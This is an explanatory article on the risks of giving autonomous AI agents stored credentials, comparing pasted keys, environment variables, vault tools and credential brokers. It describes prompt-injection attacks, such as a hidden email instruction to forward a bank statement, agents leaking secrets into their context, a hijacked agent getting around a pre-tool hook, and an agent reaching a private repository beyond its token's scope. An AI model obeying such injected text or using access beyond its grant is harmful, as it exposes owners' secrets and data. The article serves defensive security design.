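# Security risks of giving autonomous AI agents access to stored credentials

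## Credentials, agents and how a secret reaches a model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it browse websites, run code and call online services. Many of those services require a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or the long random string that a payment company issues to a customer's software. People and companies therefore give agents their own credentials, and an agent then acts with the rights of whoever provided the credential.

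Giving an agent access to stored credentials creates two main risks. An attacker can use the agent to steal the secret, which is the value inside the credential that must stay hidden, or can steer the agent into misusing its access without exposing the secret. Password managers and security companies now sell tools that mainly address theft by letting an agent use a secret that the model never reads. How much these tools help depends on the kind of credential and how it reaches the agent.

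### What each credential proves

Some credentials are for people and some are for programs. Programs mostly use theirs with an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The lifetimes below are typical, but each service sets its own.

| Credential | What it proves | How long it lasts | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The caller knows a string on file with the site | Until someone changes it | Log in from anywhere, unless the site also wants a second proof; try it on other sites |
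| One-time code | The caller holds the device or seed that generates the codes | Seconds to minutes | Complete one login, usually only with the password as well |
| API key | The request comes from a registered account | Often until someone revokes it | Anything the key permits, from any machine |
| OAuth access token | A user allowed an application to do certain things | Often minutes or hours, sometimes much longer | Those same things, until the token expires |
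| Session cookie | This browser has already logged in | Hours to weeks | Take over the session without password or code |
| Private key | The caller can produce signatures that match a public key on file | Often years | Sign in as the owner wherever a service trusts the key |

OAuth is the standard behind the screen where a user allows an app to read a calendar without giving it the password. One-time codes are less safe than they look when a password manager generates them. The software computes each code from the current time and a stored seed (vendors call this a time-based one-time password, or TOTP). Each code soon expires, but someone who steals the seed can generate valid codes for as long as the account accepts it. If one vault holds both the password and the seed, anyone who can query the vault can get both proofs of identity.

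Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, give the official definition of a bearer token: any party that possesses it can use it, "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". It works like a cloakroom ticket. API keys and session cookies usually behave the same way, though that standard does not cover them. A private key is different. The server sends a fresh challenge, the owner's device signs it, and only the signature crosses the network, so an eavesdropper on one login gains nothing for the next. (Someone who copies the key file itself has everything.)

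Jones and Hardt call for protecting bearer tokens in storage and in transport. With an agent, a token can also end up in the text that the model reads.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools. The program puts the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool into the context window, which is the text the model can read at a given moment. If the model's output contains a tool request, such as opening a file or running a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

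Anything that enters the context tends to be copied elsewhere. The program usually logs each step so that developers can trace faults. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the program saves and loads into later conversations. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the context goes there too. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the places where a single pasted key can end up: the model's context, the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, code that the model writes, and error messages. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault product for this problem, but the list follows from the ordinary design of agents.

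Suppose someone asks an agent to list which of the morning's emails need a reply. One message, from a stranger, ends with an instruction in white type on a white background to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The owner would not notice it, but the model reads it in the same context window as the owner's request and may act on it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. Web pages, code comments and the replies of other tools can also carry such instructions. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which none of ten defences was robust, and conclude that no published defence fully prevents the attack.

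In the example used from here on, a developer finds a bug and tells an agent to file an issue (a written bug report) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub accepts the report from a program only if the request includes a token. The token can get to the agent in four ways, which differ in who can read it.

### The developer pastes the key into the prompt

Including a token with a typed request takes no setup. The developer adds the token to the prompt, and the model copies it into the GitHub call it writes.

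The GitHub token is exposed to the model, the program that runs it, the company that hosts the model, anyone with access to the chat history or logs, and every tool to which the model passes the token. It can also appear in a later conversation if the agent's memory saved the exchange. The developer can hardly track down every copy, so the practical remedy is to revoke the token at GitHub and issue a new one. Kenney and colleagues add that a long-lived bearer token remains usable outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls.

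According to 1Password, a password-manager company that sells an alternative, developers often give agents access by passing credentials through prompts, copying them into local files or writing them into code repositories. BetaKit's *OpenAI partners with 1Password to secure coding agent Codex* reports this claim without figures.

### The key lies in a variable or file that the agent can read

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. The developer might store the token under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The model can then write a command that refers to the variable by name. The computer fills in the value only when the command runs, so the token doesn't have to enter the model's context.

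However, nothing enforces that. One short command lists every environment variable with its value. If the model runs it while looking for the cause of a failed login, the output enters the context and the secret is copied from there, just as it would be if someone had pasted it in. The same happens if the agent opens the file where the developer saved the token.

In Techstackups' *AI Agents Still Need Passwords*, an engineer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a password stored in plain text as a variable in a settings file. The password entered the conversation each time the agent read the variable, and it could also have accidentally ended up in logs or a shared code repository. The engineer considered this acceptable for little beyond a throwaway account on a test server.

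If the token is in an environment variable, the agent's own program can read it, and so can any program it launches with the same environment. If the token is in a file, any other software with permission to open that file can read it too. Once a command prints the token, the model and everyone with access to its context can also read it, and the developer may not notice.

### The agent fetches the key from a vault in plain text

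A vault is encrypted storage for secrets, with rules on who may use or retrieve them. Moving the token to a vault removes it from the settings file but does not keep it from the model. A product from the password-manager company Bitwarden shows why.

Bitwarden offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* defines as a protocol for language models or agents to call tools through standardised definitions. The server is a small program on the user's own machine that connects the agent to the vault. Filing the issue would go like this:

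1. The developer unlocks the vault, and the server holds a session token that keeps it open.
2. The model outputs a call to the server's `get` tool with a search term such as "github".
3. The server has Bitwarden's command-line program decrypt the matching item, and returns the contents.
4. The agent's program adds the result, GitHub token included, to the context window.
5. The model copies the token into its request to GitHub.

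In the README that comes with its server code, Bitwarden warns that an assistant with access can "read vault items including passwords, secure notes, and sensitive data", and that the assistant's answers may expose them. This is from the copy in the tool directory Glama in September 2026. The README's sample requests include "Get my credentials for github", and none of the `get` tool's five parameters masks a value. In its overview of its agent products, Bitwarden also describes retrieving a password or a one-time code as a normal use of the server.

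The master password, which opens the vault, is better protected than the passwords inside it, which go to the model in full. The `unlock` tool makes the operating system open a password window instead of accepting the password as input, and the model receives only a message that the unlocking succeeded or failed. This is an improvement on the launch demonstration, where the user typed the master password into the chat, as a critic on the Bitwarden community forum complained.

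Bitwarden also said in its announcement that the server preserves "zero-knowledge encryption", meaning that the user's device encrypts the vault and the company holds only data it cannot decrypt. This can be true even while the GitHub token is in a model's context. On its page about agent security, Bitwarden promises that no person, machine or AI agent can get at a credential "without the keys to the vault", but an agent with an unlocked session effectively has those keys. Encryption protects the token from a thief who copies the stored vault, but not from an agent that the user has allowed to read it.

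Some of the publicity went further. In its launch release, Bitwarden promised retrieval without "exposing sensitive information", and Help Net Security's *Bitwarden advances passkeys and credential risk controls* (2026) repeated in January that agents could retrieve credentials "without exposing raw secrets". Both claims contradict the README if showing a secret to the model counts as exposing it. The Techstackups engineer, who had Claude Code log in to a web application through the server, reported that the agent received the full password in plain text and had access to the entire vault. The engineer called the server "a vault access tool, not a credential isolation tool", and the documentation supports that description.

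Bitwarden strongly recommends running the server with a model on the user's own hardware. This keeps secrets from a hosting company, but the model can still read them. The forum critic pointed out that an agent must pass a password to another tool to use it, and if that tool can reach the internet, a prompt injection can make the agent send the password out through it. The GitHub token is not the only credential at risk, since a hostile comment under a bug report could direct the model to fetch the developer's bank login. The Techstackups engineer advises using a separate Bitwarden account that contains only what the agent needs. This limits the loss, though the token still passes through the model's context.

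Every party that could read a pasted token can therefore read this secret, and so can the server and the command-line program that handle it on the way. The model can also read everything else in the open vault, which pasting the token would not have exposed.

Some vault tools avoid returning the secret to the model. Techstackups mentions another server, Passwd MCP, that gives the agent an item's details with the password blanked out. Bitwarden also has a newer toolkit, the Agent Access SDK, which is still in early testing. In *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything*, Bitwarden says the user approves one credential at a time, and the software places it in the environment of a single child process, a program launched for the task.

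### Another component uses the key for the agent

In the last arrangement, the model writes the issue's title and text and names the connection to use. A credential broker, a separate program that holds the token, adds the token to the request on its way to GitHub. Kenney and colleagues tested this mechanism on their company's product with a simpler request, for the logged-in user's profile. The code in the agent's sandbox contained no key and sent no authorisation header, but GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so something outside the code must have supplied the token.

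OpenAI documents a related setup for developers who build agents on its platform. The developer stores a GitHub token and the address of GitHub's MCP server in a vault on the platform once, then passes only the vault's ID when starting a session. A password manager can serve the same purpose for website logins. Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials* (2026) describes one that fills in the password itself after the user approves with a fingerprint.

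Some tools give the secret to a child process rather than to the model. With 1Password's command-line program, which the Techstackups engineer also tried, the agent works with a reference to the stored secret. The program looks up the real value, passes it to one child process as an environment variable, and masks it if that process prints it. The model normally reads only the reference. But the agent chooses which command runs in the child process, and a command could write the value to a file for the agent to open afterwards. The mask would not prevent this, because it covers only printed output. Bitwarden's toolkit also puts the secret into a child process, so its protection also depends on what that process does with the secret.

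A full broker limits who can read the token to the broker itself, whoever administers it, and GitHub, which has to check it. The model, the agent's code and the conversation logs contain only the name of the connection, unless the broker or GitHub sends the token back in a reply. The agent can still have the broker file a hundred issues, or delete a repository if the token permits it.

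## Why a stored credential carries different risks with an agent than with a person

Long before language models existed, computer scientists dealt with programs that misused their legitimate access, such as compilers that could write to protected files. Their work explains much of what can go wrong when an agent has a credential. Comparing the agent with a person and with an ordinary script shows which part of the problem is new.

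### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One, least privilege, means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Another, complete mediation, means that the system should check every access to every object. Designers should be wary of relying on an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

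If a developer wants an agent to file a bug report, least privilege calls for a token that can only create issues in one repository. Complete mediation is harder to achieve. GitHub checks whether the token permits each request, but it cannot check whether the developer asked for it. If a hostile comment leads the agent to file a second issue containing a private file, GitHub will accept it because the token permits creating issues.

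*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that holding a credential is not enough to show that an action is authorised. The system must also establish that the right person delegated that action for that task. This is difficult because a person makes the request, a model chooses the action, another program may hold the credential, and an outside service such as GitHub receives only the final call.

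### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, where Tymshare had given it permission to write. It also wrote statistics about the use of the programming language to a file there called STAT.

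Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned the name specified BILL as the file for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records, even though the customer never had the right to change them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes have good reason to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. He attributes the vulnerability to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and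 its licence, and "no way to keep them apart". A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own legitimate authority for someone else's purpose.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using. This soon proved inadequate, because some applications drew on more than two authorities. Hardy favoured capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

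Capabilities would help less with an agent. The compiler produced statistics and debugging output in separate jobs, so its programmers knew the purpose of each write. A language model receives the developer's request and a stranger's comment as text in one context window. Even if the agent had separate capabilities for the issue tracker and the bank, a hidden instruction could still lead it to use the one for the bank.

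Recent papers define the attack in two ways, and the difference matters for defence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes R for the set of pairs (party, resource) in which the party may access the resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent *a* accesses a resource *t* for a user *u*, and

(*u*, *t*) ∉ R, but (*a*, *t*) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has administrative access and runs the query. A system can prevent this by checking the employee's rights instead of the agent's.

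*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any case where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Only this definition covers the email with a hidden instruction to forward a bank statement. The owner is entitled to see the statement, so a check of the owner's rights would find nothing wrong.

### Ambient authority

The Tymshare compiler never had to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right person. Unix-like systems such as macOS and Linux treat files this way. A program names a file without presenting a credential, and whether it can open the file depends on the account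 it runs under.

A program that cannot tell its authorities apart cannot use each one only for its intended purpose. Separate keys let it do so but do not guarantee that it will. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door can still become a confused deputy. People also cannot label a key if they don't notice that it has been added to the ring.

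*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows how much authority ordinary programs get in this way. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in a window, respond to clicks and perhaps save one file, yet on the common operating systems of the time it could also read the player's email. The paper also compares two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names and must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes them to the copying program, which needs no other access, though in practice it still has it.

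An agent that a developer starts from a terminal without a sandbox can, like `cp`, access everything the developer's account can access, even if the developer only wants it to file one issue.

### Possessing a secret and being able to use it

Kenney and colleagues divide the misuse of an agent's credential into five stages:

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret into a prompt, a source file, a tool definition or a server's configuration.
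2. Propagation: the agent's software copies the secret into logs, memory and the other places already described.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious reply from a tool or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: a token with broad permissions lets the agent read, change, delete or publish data, run up computing costs, or get into other systems.
5. Persistence: someone who has copied a long-lived token goes on using it elsewhere.

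If the GitHub token stays with a broker from the start, introduction and propagation do not happen, and the logs contain no copy for an attacker to find. Kenney and colleagues argue that custody alone does not address execution or persistence. A hostile comment can still trigger a request to delete a repository. Hiding a token does not narrow its permissions, so a broker that only adds the token will pass the request on if the token permits deletion.

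Their claim about persistence needs qualifying. If no copy of the token leaves the broker, an attacker has nothing to reuse later, and their own threat ratings put token replay lower with a vault in place. But if the token permits it, an attacker could still get lasting access by having the agent add the attacker's key to the repository, where it would keep working after the agent had stopped.

Possessing a secret is therefore different from only being able to use it. Anyone who possesses the GitHub token can copy it, pass it on and use it from any machine, bypassing the broker, until the developer revokes it. Someone who can only use the token through the broker loses access when the developer disconnects the agent. Until then, the developer can have the broker record each request and refuse some of them.

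Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a credential broker in *CapSeal*. They object to the usual arrangement because it lets an agent both use and reveal the same credential. Anyone who can steer the model can make it paraphrase the secret or pass it to another tool. Their design instead gives the agent permission to perform a narrow action, without giving it a key it could export.

Miller and Shapiro had drawn a more general version of the distinction. They use "permission" for what a program may do to an object directly, and "authority" to also include the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file even though he has no permission to. An agent behind a broker is in Bob's position. So is an attacker whose text the agent follows, even though the attacker has no secret and no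 connection to the broker.

Withholding the credential from the agent is thus only one defence. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also lists credentials with explicit limits, and mechanisms that track an agent's actions and withdraw its rights. Limits on authority can still allow leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. For example, an agent that may file bug reports in a public issue tracker can include anything it has read.

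### A person, a script and an agent with the same token

Suppose a developer, a nightly script and an agent each have the same GitHub token, which allows changes to several repositories. Neither Kenney and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues compared measurements of people and agents, so the comparison here is based on how the developer, the script and the agent work.

| | Person | Ordinary script | AI agent |
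|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the secret | Notes, chat messages, browser | Settings file, sometimes logs | The same places as a script, plus model context, chat history and saved memory |
| Effect of text from strangers | Can persuade or deceive | Little, unless the code has a bug | Can redirect the agent |
| Speed | A few actions a minute | Very fast, with fixed actions | Fast, with actions chosen along the way |
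| Unusual requests | May refuse or ask a colleague | Cannot recognise them | May refuse or ask, without any guarantee |
| Supervision | Present for each action | Often none | Often none |
| Name in the audit log | The person's account | Often a shared account | Often the owner's account or a shared one |
| Sanctions | Dismissal, prosecution | None | None |

A developer who reads "delete the old repository before closing this bug" in a stranger's comment will normally ignore it or ask who wrote it. Companies train models to ignore such instructions too, but no published defence guarantees that they always will. A phishing email has to fool each employee separately, but many agents run on the same few models, so an attacker can refine a hidden instruction against a private copy of one agent and then try it on many others.

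An agent can also do damage without an attacker. An employee who thinks a bug fix requires deleting a repository will probably check with someone first. An agent may do the same, but its caution comes from training and instructions, and neither is reliable enough to replace a check outside the model. Kenney and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point".

Speed makes such mistakes more damaging. Filing a hundred issues by hand takes hours, and the developer would notice the error well before the end. An agent can file them in minutes while the developer is asleep. Surapani and colleagues hold that a person should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to whoever delegated it, keep it within the limits of that delegation and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

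An agent's actions are hard to trace when systems record them under the name of the credential's owner. Saltzer and Schroeder call whoever receives permissions in a system a principal, and treat the principal as the unit of accountability. If an agent uses a developer's personal token, GitHub records the agent's actions under the developer's name. The record of a deleted file would look the same whether the developer deleted it, the agent deleted it by mistake, or a stranger's comment led the agent to delete it. Giving the agent a separate account would show that the developer didn't delete the file, but not whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) assigns only two papers to the category that covers how agents get limited credentials and how a service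 traces a request to a person.

Most employees who could misuse a token do not, partly because the risk of losing their jobs deters them. A model has no job to lose, so whoever gave it the token has to prevent misuse in some other way.

In some respects the person is the greater risk. People type passwords into imitation websites. Origin binding prevents this in software by allowing a credential to be sent only to the site or service for which the owner stored it. This protection comes from the software around the agent, and a person with a password manager gets much of it too. People also reuse passwords, so a break-in at one site exposes their accounts at others, whereas a program can easily use a different random password for each. Some employees steal on purpose, and they know which data is valuable, can wait months for an opportunity and may copy a token before they leave the company.

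Most of the agent's other disadvantages also apply to scripts. A nightly script may keep a long-lived key in a settings file, run unattended at full speed and appear in the logs under an account that several programs share. The Tymshare compiler was an ordinary program too. But a script's author chooses its actions in advance, and a stranger who controls the text it processes normally needs a bug in the code to change them. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. The same token is riskier with an agent than with a script that does one fixed job, because the agent works as fast as a script but can, to some extent, be persuaded as a person can.

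### A permission that depended on an open editor

Agents and scripts can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Gabriel Huang (2026) reports such a case in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*. Huang ran an agent called OpenClaw around the clock on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it a GitHub token for the one repository it was supposed to work on.

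Huang also worked on the Raspberry Pi remotely, with the code editor VS Code and a connection over SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer. SSH can let the remote machine use keys stored on the user's own computer, and Huang had switched this feature off. The test went like this:

1. Through VS Code, Huang started a background program in tmux, a tool that keeps a terminal session running after the user disconnects, and then closed the connection.
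2. Huang asked the agent over WhatsApp to restart the program, and the agent did so inside the tmux session.
3. Huang asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository from the same session. This failed. Git, the program that fetches the code, tried to get a login through VS Code, but the editor was not connected.
4. Huang reconnected VS Code to work on something else and repeated the request. This time the agent copied the repository, including a file called `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`.

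Only the editor's connection had changed. While VS Code was connected to the Raspberry Pi, it provided a credential helper there, a small service that supplies Git with a login. Huang attributes this to being signed in to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Any program running under Huang's user account could use the helper, including the agent's session. Nobody had approved the access or changed a setting, and the careful limits on the agent's own token did not prevent it.

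This is a clear case of ambient authority. The agent asked Git for a repository without selecting a credential, and whether the request succeeded depended on what else was running. Huang considers the helper harmless in a short session with a person at the keyboard, who knows which credentials are available and decides when to use them. But the tmux session stayed open day and night while VS Code connected and disconnected. If someone had tested the agent's access while VS Code was disconnected, as in step 3, the setup would have looked safe.

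The evidence is one person's account of one machine. Huang asked for the private repository by name, so the test shows that the agent could reach it, not that it would look there unprompted or that anyone has attacked an agent this way. Huang notes that the flaw also applies to scheduled scripts, and expects similar trouble from other tools that forward logins for convenience, such as command-line programs for cloud services. But to make a script reach the private repository, someone would have to write that into its code, while Huang only had to send the agent a message.

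Signing out of Copilot is the most direct fix, according to Huang, and running the agent on a separate machine also reduces the risk. A broker for the agent's own GitHub token would not have prevented the access, because the agent used a different credential.

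## Credential brokers: using an API key through an opaque identifier

A credential broker lets an agent use an API key without receiving it. The agent sends the broker an opaque identifier, which points to the key but reveals nothing about its value. The identifier may be the name of a connection, a dummy string in place of the key, or a random handle that the broker issues for one task. The broker then inserts the real key into the request outside the model's view, a step called secret injection. Some brokers need no identifier because they choose the key based on the address the agent calls.

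Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, released an open-source broker called Agent Vault in April 2026 and a commercial successor three months later. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* announces the successor and names Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare among the companies that use the same approach. By October, Infisical was also calling its commercial product Agent Vault. The versions handle requests in much the same way. Most public information about such products comes from vendors' documentation, which is good evidence of a broker's design but weaker evidence of how it behaves under attack.

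### One request from start to finish

Suppose the developer's agent again has to file an issue on GitHub, this time through Infisical's broker. The developer launches the agent with a command that sets the environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tells most programs to send their web traffic through another program, here the broker. The command also gives the agent a dummy value in place of the GitHub token. The request then goes like this:

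1. The agent's program sends a request to create an issue, with the dummy value where the token should be.
2. The broker checks which agent is calling.
3. The broker looks for a rule that matches the host and, if the rule has such limits, the method and path.
4. The broker removes any credential that the agent attached and inserts the real token.
5. The broker forwards the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub replies, and the broker passes the reply to the agent. Some brokers first remove any copy of the token from it.
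7. The broker logs the request.

An ordinary proxy cannot insert the token because web requests are normally encrypted. Infisical's *Agent Vault* describes a workaround. When the agent's program asks the broker for a connection to `api.github.com`, the broker answers as if it were GitHub, using a certificate it has made for that name. The program accepts the certificate because it has been set up to trust Infisical's certificate authority, which signs such certificates. The broker can now read and change the request. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub, whose certificate it checks in the normal way. Infisical chose this method because an agent may call a service through a command-line program, a code library or an MCP tool, and nearly all of these send HTTPS requests.

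The broker identifies the caller by a short-lived token that the agent sends with each request. According to Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, the broker rejects a request without a valid token before doing anything else. It then looks up the services for which the agent has the Proxy permission, which lets the broker add a secret to the agent's traffic without letting the agent read the secret. Someone who stole the agent's token could not use it to fetch the GitHub token, but could send requests through the broker to the same services as the agent. Infisical therefore advises administrators to make the broker reachable only from the machines that run agents.

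Matching the host provides origin binding for APIs. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send its dummy value to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the dummy. Infisical's broker also fixes the destination when the connection opens, so the agent cannot open a connection to GitHub and then redirect the request elsewhere. Infisical's current product also lets an administrator restrict a service to certain methods and path prefixes. For example, a rule could allow `POST` requests, which create things, only on paths that begin with one repository's issues path. For MCP servers, Anthropic and OpenAI tie each stored token to the server's address.

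The broker can add the real key as a request header or replace a dummy value that the agent has sent. Replacement works only if the agent's program sends the dummy unchanged. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that some programs reject a dummy because it has the wrong format. Docker, which runs agents in sandboxes behind a similar proxy, has a setting for programs that check the format. Signed requests are harder to handle because the program doesn't send the secret. Programs that call Amazon's cloud service AWS, for example, use the secret to sign the request and send only the signature. The broker has no dummy to replace, and a signature calculated from the dummy is invalid. The broker would have to calculate the signature itself, or the program would need the real key. Infisical lets an administrator give an agent real values for use in its own code, but the broker does not protect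 those values.

GitHub's reply normally contains the new issue's number but no secret. CapSeal, a research broker by Jin and colleagues, removes credentials from replies anyway. Anthropic's system changes only outgoing requests.

A broker's log makes an agent's actions only partly traceable. Infisical's log records the method, host, path and result of each request, along with the person or machine identity that started the agent, so agents that share an identity can't be told apart. CapSeal also links its log entries cryptographically, so a later check would reveal whether someone had changed one.

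### Where the secret exists in plain text

GitHub must receive the real token, so some program has to hold it in readable form, at least briefly. The designs differ mainly in how separate that program is from the agent.

The secret comes closest to the agent in `asm-exec`, a tool from AWS for coding agents. The agent writes a command containing a reference such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/api-token}}`. The tool looks up the secret, puts the real value into the command and runs it. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* states that the plain text never enters the agent's context window. During the run, however, the plain text is in the tool's memory and in the command's arguments, which other programs can list on a standard Linux machine. As with 1Password's command-line program, the agent chooses the command. If it chose `echo`, which prints its arguments, the secret would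 presumably appear in the output, since AWS mentions no masking. AWS also doesn't describe any rule that ties a secret to a host, so the agent could have the tool send the secret to any address.

AWS adds a hook that runs before each tool call and blocks direct requests for a secret's value. But `asm-exec` needs an identity available on the machine with permission to read the secret, and an agent that got around the hook could use that same permission. AWS calls the arrangement "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". It should keep a cooperative agent from accidentally printing a password, but a hijacked agent has several ways around it.

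Infisical's broker can also run on the agent's computer, but its *How Agent Vault Works* acknowledges that this provides no isolation, because software with enough rights on the computer could access the broker's secrets. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the credentials in this setup. For a team, Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine, where the agent has no access to the program that holds the secrets. The broker keeps fetched secrets in memory to avoid looking them up for every request, and drops them after an agent has been idle for about ten minutes.

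ZenML, a company that makes software for machine-learning workflows, published a small example that runs the agent's commands in one container and the proxy in another. Anyone can check the separation by searching each container's environment variables for the token, which appears in full in the proxy's container but not in the agent's.

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service that runs agents for customers, originally ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker with the stolen tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the engineers did not rely on narrower tokens because that would have meant assuming what Claude could not do with them, and a more capable model might prove the assumption wrong. Instead, they moved the tokens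 out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

The method depends on the tool. For MCP tools, a proxy outside the sandbox receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and makes the call. Even the program that runs the agent loop never handles the credential. For command-line programs, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced environment variables that contain only a placeholder. The system replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves for an approved domain.

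For Git, the system uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox during set-up, then wires the token into the Git remote, the setting for where Git fetches and sends changes. The agent can then fetch and send code without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how the wiring works, which matters because Git can store a token as part of the remote's address, in a plain text file that any code in the sandbox could read. Anthropic's statement that the tokens are never reachable from the sandbox would rule this out. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a proxy that fetches GitHub tokens on demand from a separate vault, so the remote may point to that proxy.

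Anthropic's vault encrypts each credential before storing it, and the API accepts secrets but never returns them. Customers still have to trust Anthropic with the keys, because its proxy needs them in plain text. Customers who run the sandbox on their own machines can get the same placeholder behaviour by running their own proxy.

CapSeal's broker runs as a separate process on the agent's computer and relies on the operating system to isolate it from the agent. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with root access (full administrative control) from their threat model, since such attackers could read the broker's memory or replace its program.

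| Design | What the agent has | Where the secret is in plain text | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| `asm-exec` | A reference to the secret | The tool's memory and the command's arguments | The agent, if it picks a command that prints or saves the value; other programs on the machine |
| Agent Vault on the agent's machine | A dummy value or nothing | The broker's memory | Software with enough rights on that machine, possibly including the agent |
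| Agent Vault on a separate machine | A dummy value or nothing, plus its own access token | The broker's memory | That machine's administrators and anyone who breaks into it |
| Managed Agents | A placeholder or a connection to a proxy | The proxy outside the sandbox | The proxy's operator and anyone who breaks into it |
| CapSeal | A handle | The broker process on the same machine | Anyone with root access |

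### CapSeal's handle and acceptance checks

With Infisical's broker, the dummy value only marks where the key goes, and the agent's identity determines what the agent may do. Jin and colleagues attach the limits to the identifier itself. An agent registers a session with the broker and requests a capability for one purpose. Following its policy, the broker grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. If the request is granted, the agent gets an identifier that works only in that session, until an expiry time and for a set number of calls.

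The capability also has a scope. In one of the paper's examples, the agent may send `POST` requests to one path on one host, and the request body must match a schema, a formal description of the fields and types it may contain. For the GitHub issue, a schema could allow only a title and text.

When the agent uses the handle, the broker makes these checks in order:

1. The session is active and the handle belongs to it. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so a process cannot claim to be another one.
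2. The message is new. It must have a higher sequence number than the last one, a nonce (a value for one-time use) that the broker has not seen before, and a recent timestamp. An attacker who records a message therefore cannot send it again.
3. Nobody has revoked the handle, it has not expired, and it has calls left.
4. The policy allows this particular request.
5. The request fits the scope. For a web request, this covers the method, host, path, size, headers and body.

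Only then does the broker fetch the secret and act. In simplified form:

```
invoke(process, session, handle, request, seq, nonce, time):
    cap = find_capability(handle)
    refuse unless session is active and belongs to process
    refuse unless cap exists and belongs to session
    refuse unless seq > last seq, nonce is new, time is recent
    refuse if cap is revoked, expired or out of calls
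    refuse unless policy allows (session, cap, request)
    refuse unless request fits cap.scope
    secret = read_store(cap.secret_id)
    reply  = perform(request, secret)
    write_log(session, cap, request, reply)  # never the secret
    return reply with any copy of secret removed
```

The paper is inconsistent about when the broker checks the request body against the schema. In one passage, the broker checks it after inserting the credential. In another, the broker refuses a mismatched request before using the credential. The pseudocode follows the second version, which is safer and matches the paper's general description of the sequence.

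These checks make a stolen handle much less useful than a stolen bearer token, because the handle does not work from another process or after the session ends. They do little against a hidden instruction that makes the agent itself use the handle, because the schema limits the form of a request but not its meaning. Someone also has to write a scope and a schema for each kind of task, which is easy for filing issues but much harder for open-ended work.

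### Why CapSeal runs SSH commands itself

An API key has to be part of the request, but an SSH private key is only used to sign a challenge, so a broker could keep the key and sign on the AI agent's behalf. SSH has a feature for this called agent forwarding, where "agent" means a small program that holds keys. Huang had switched this feature off on the Raspberry Pi.

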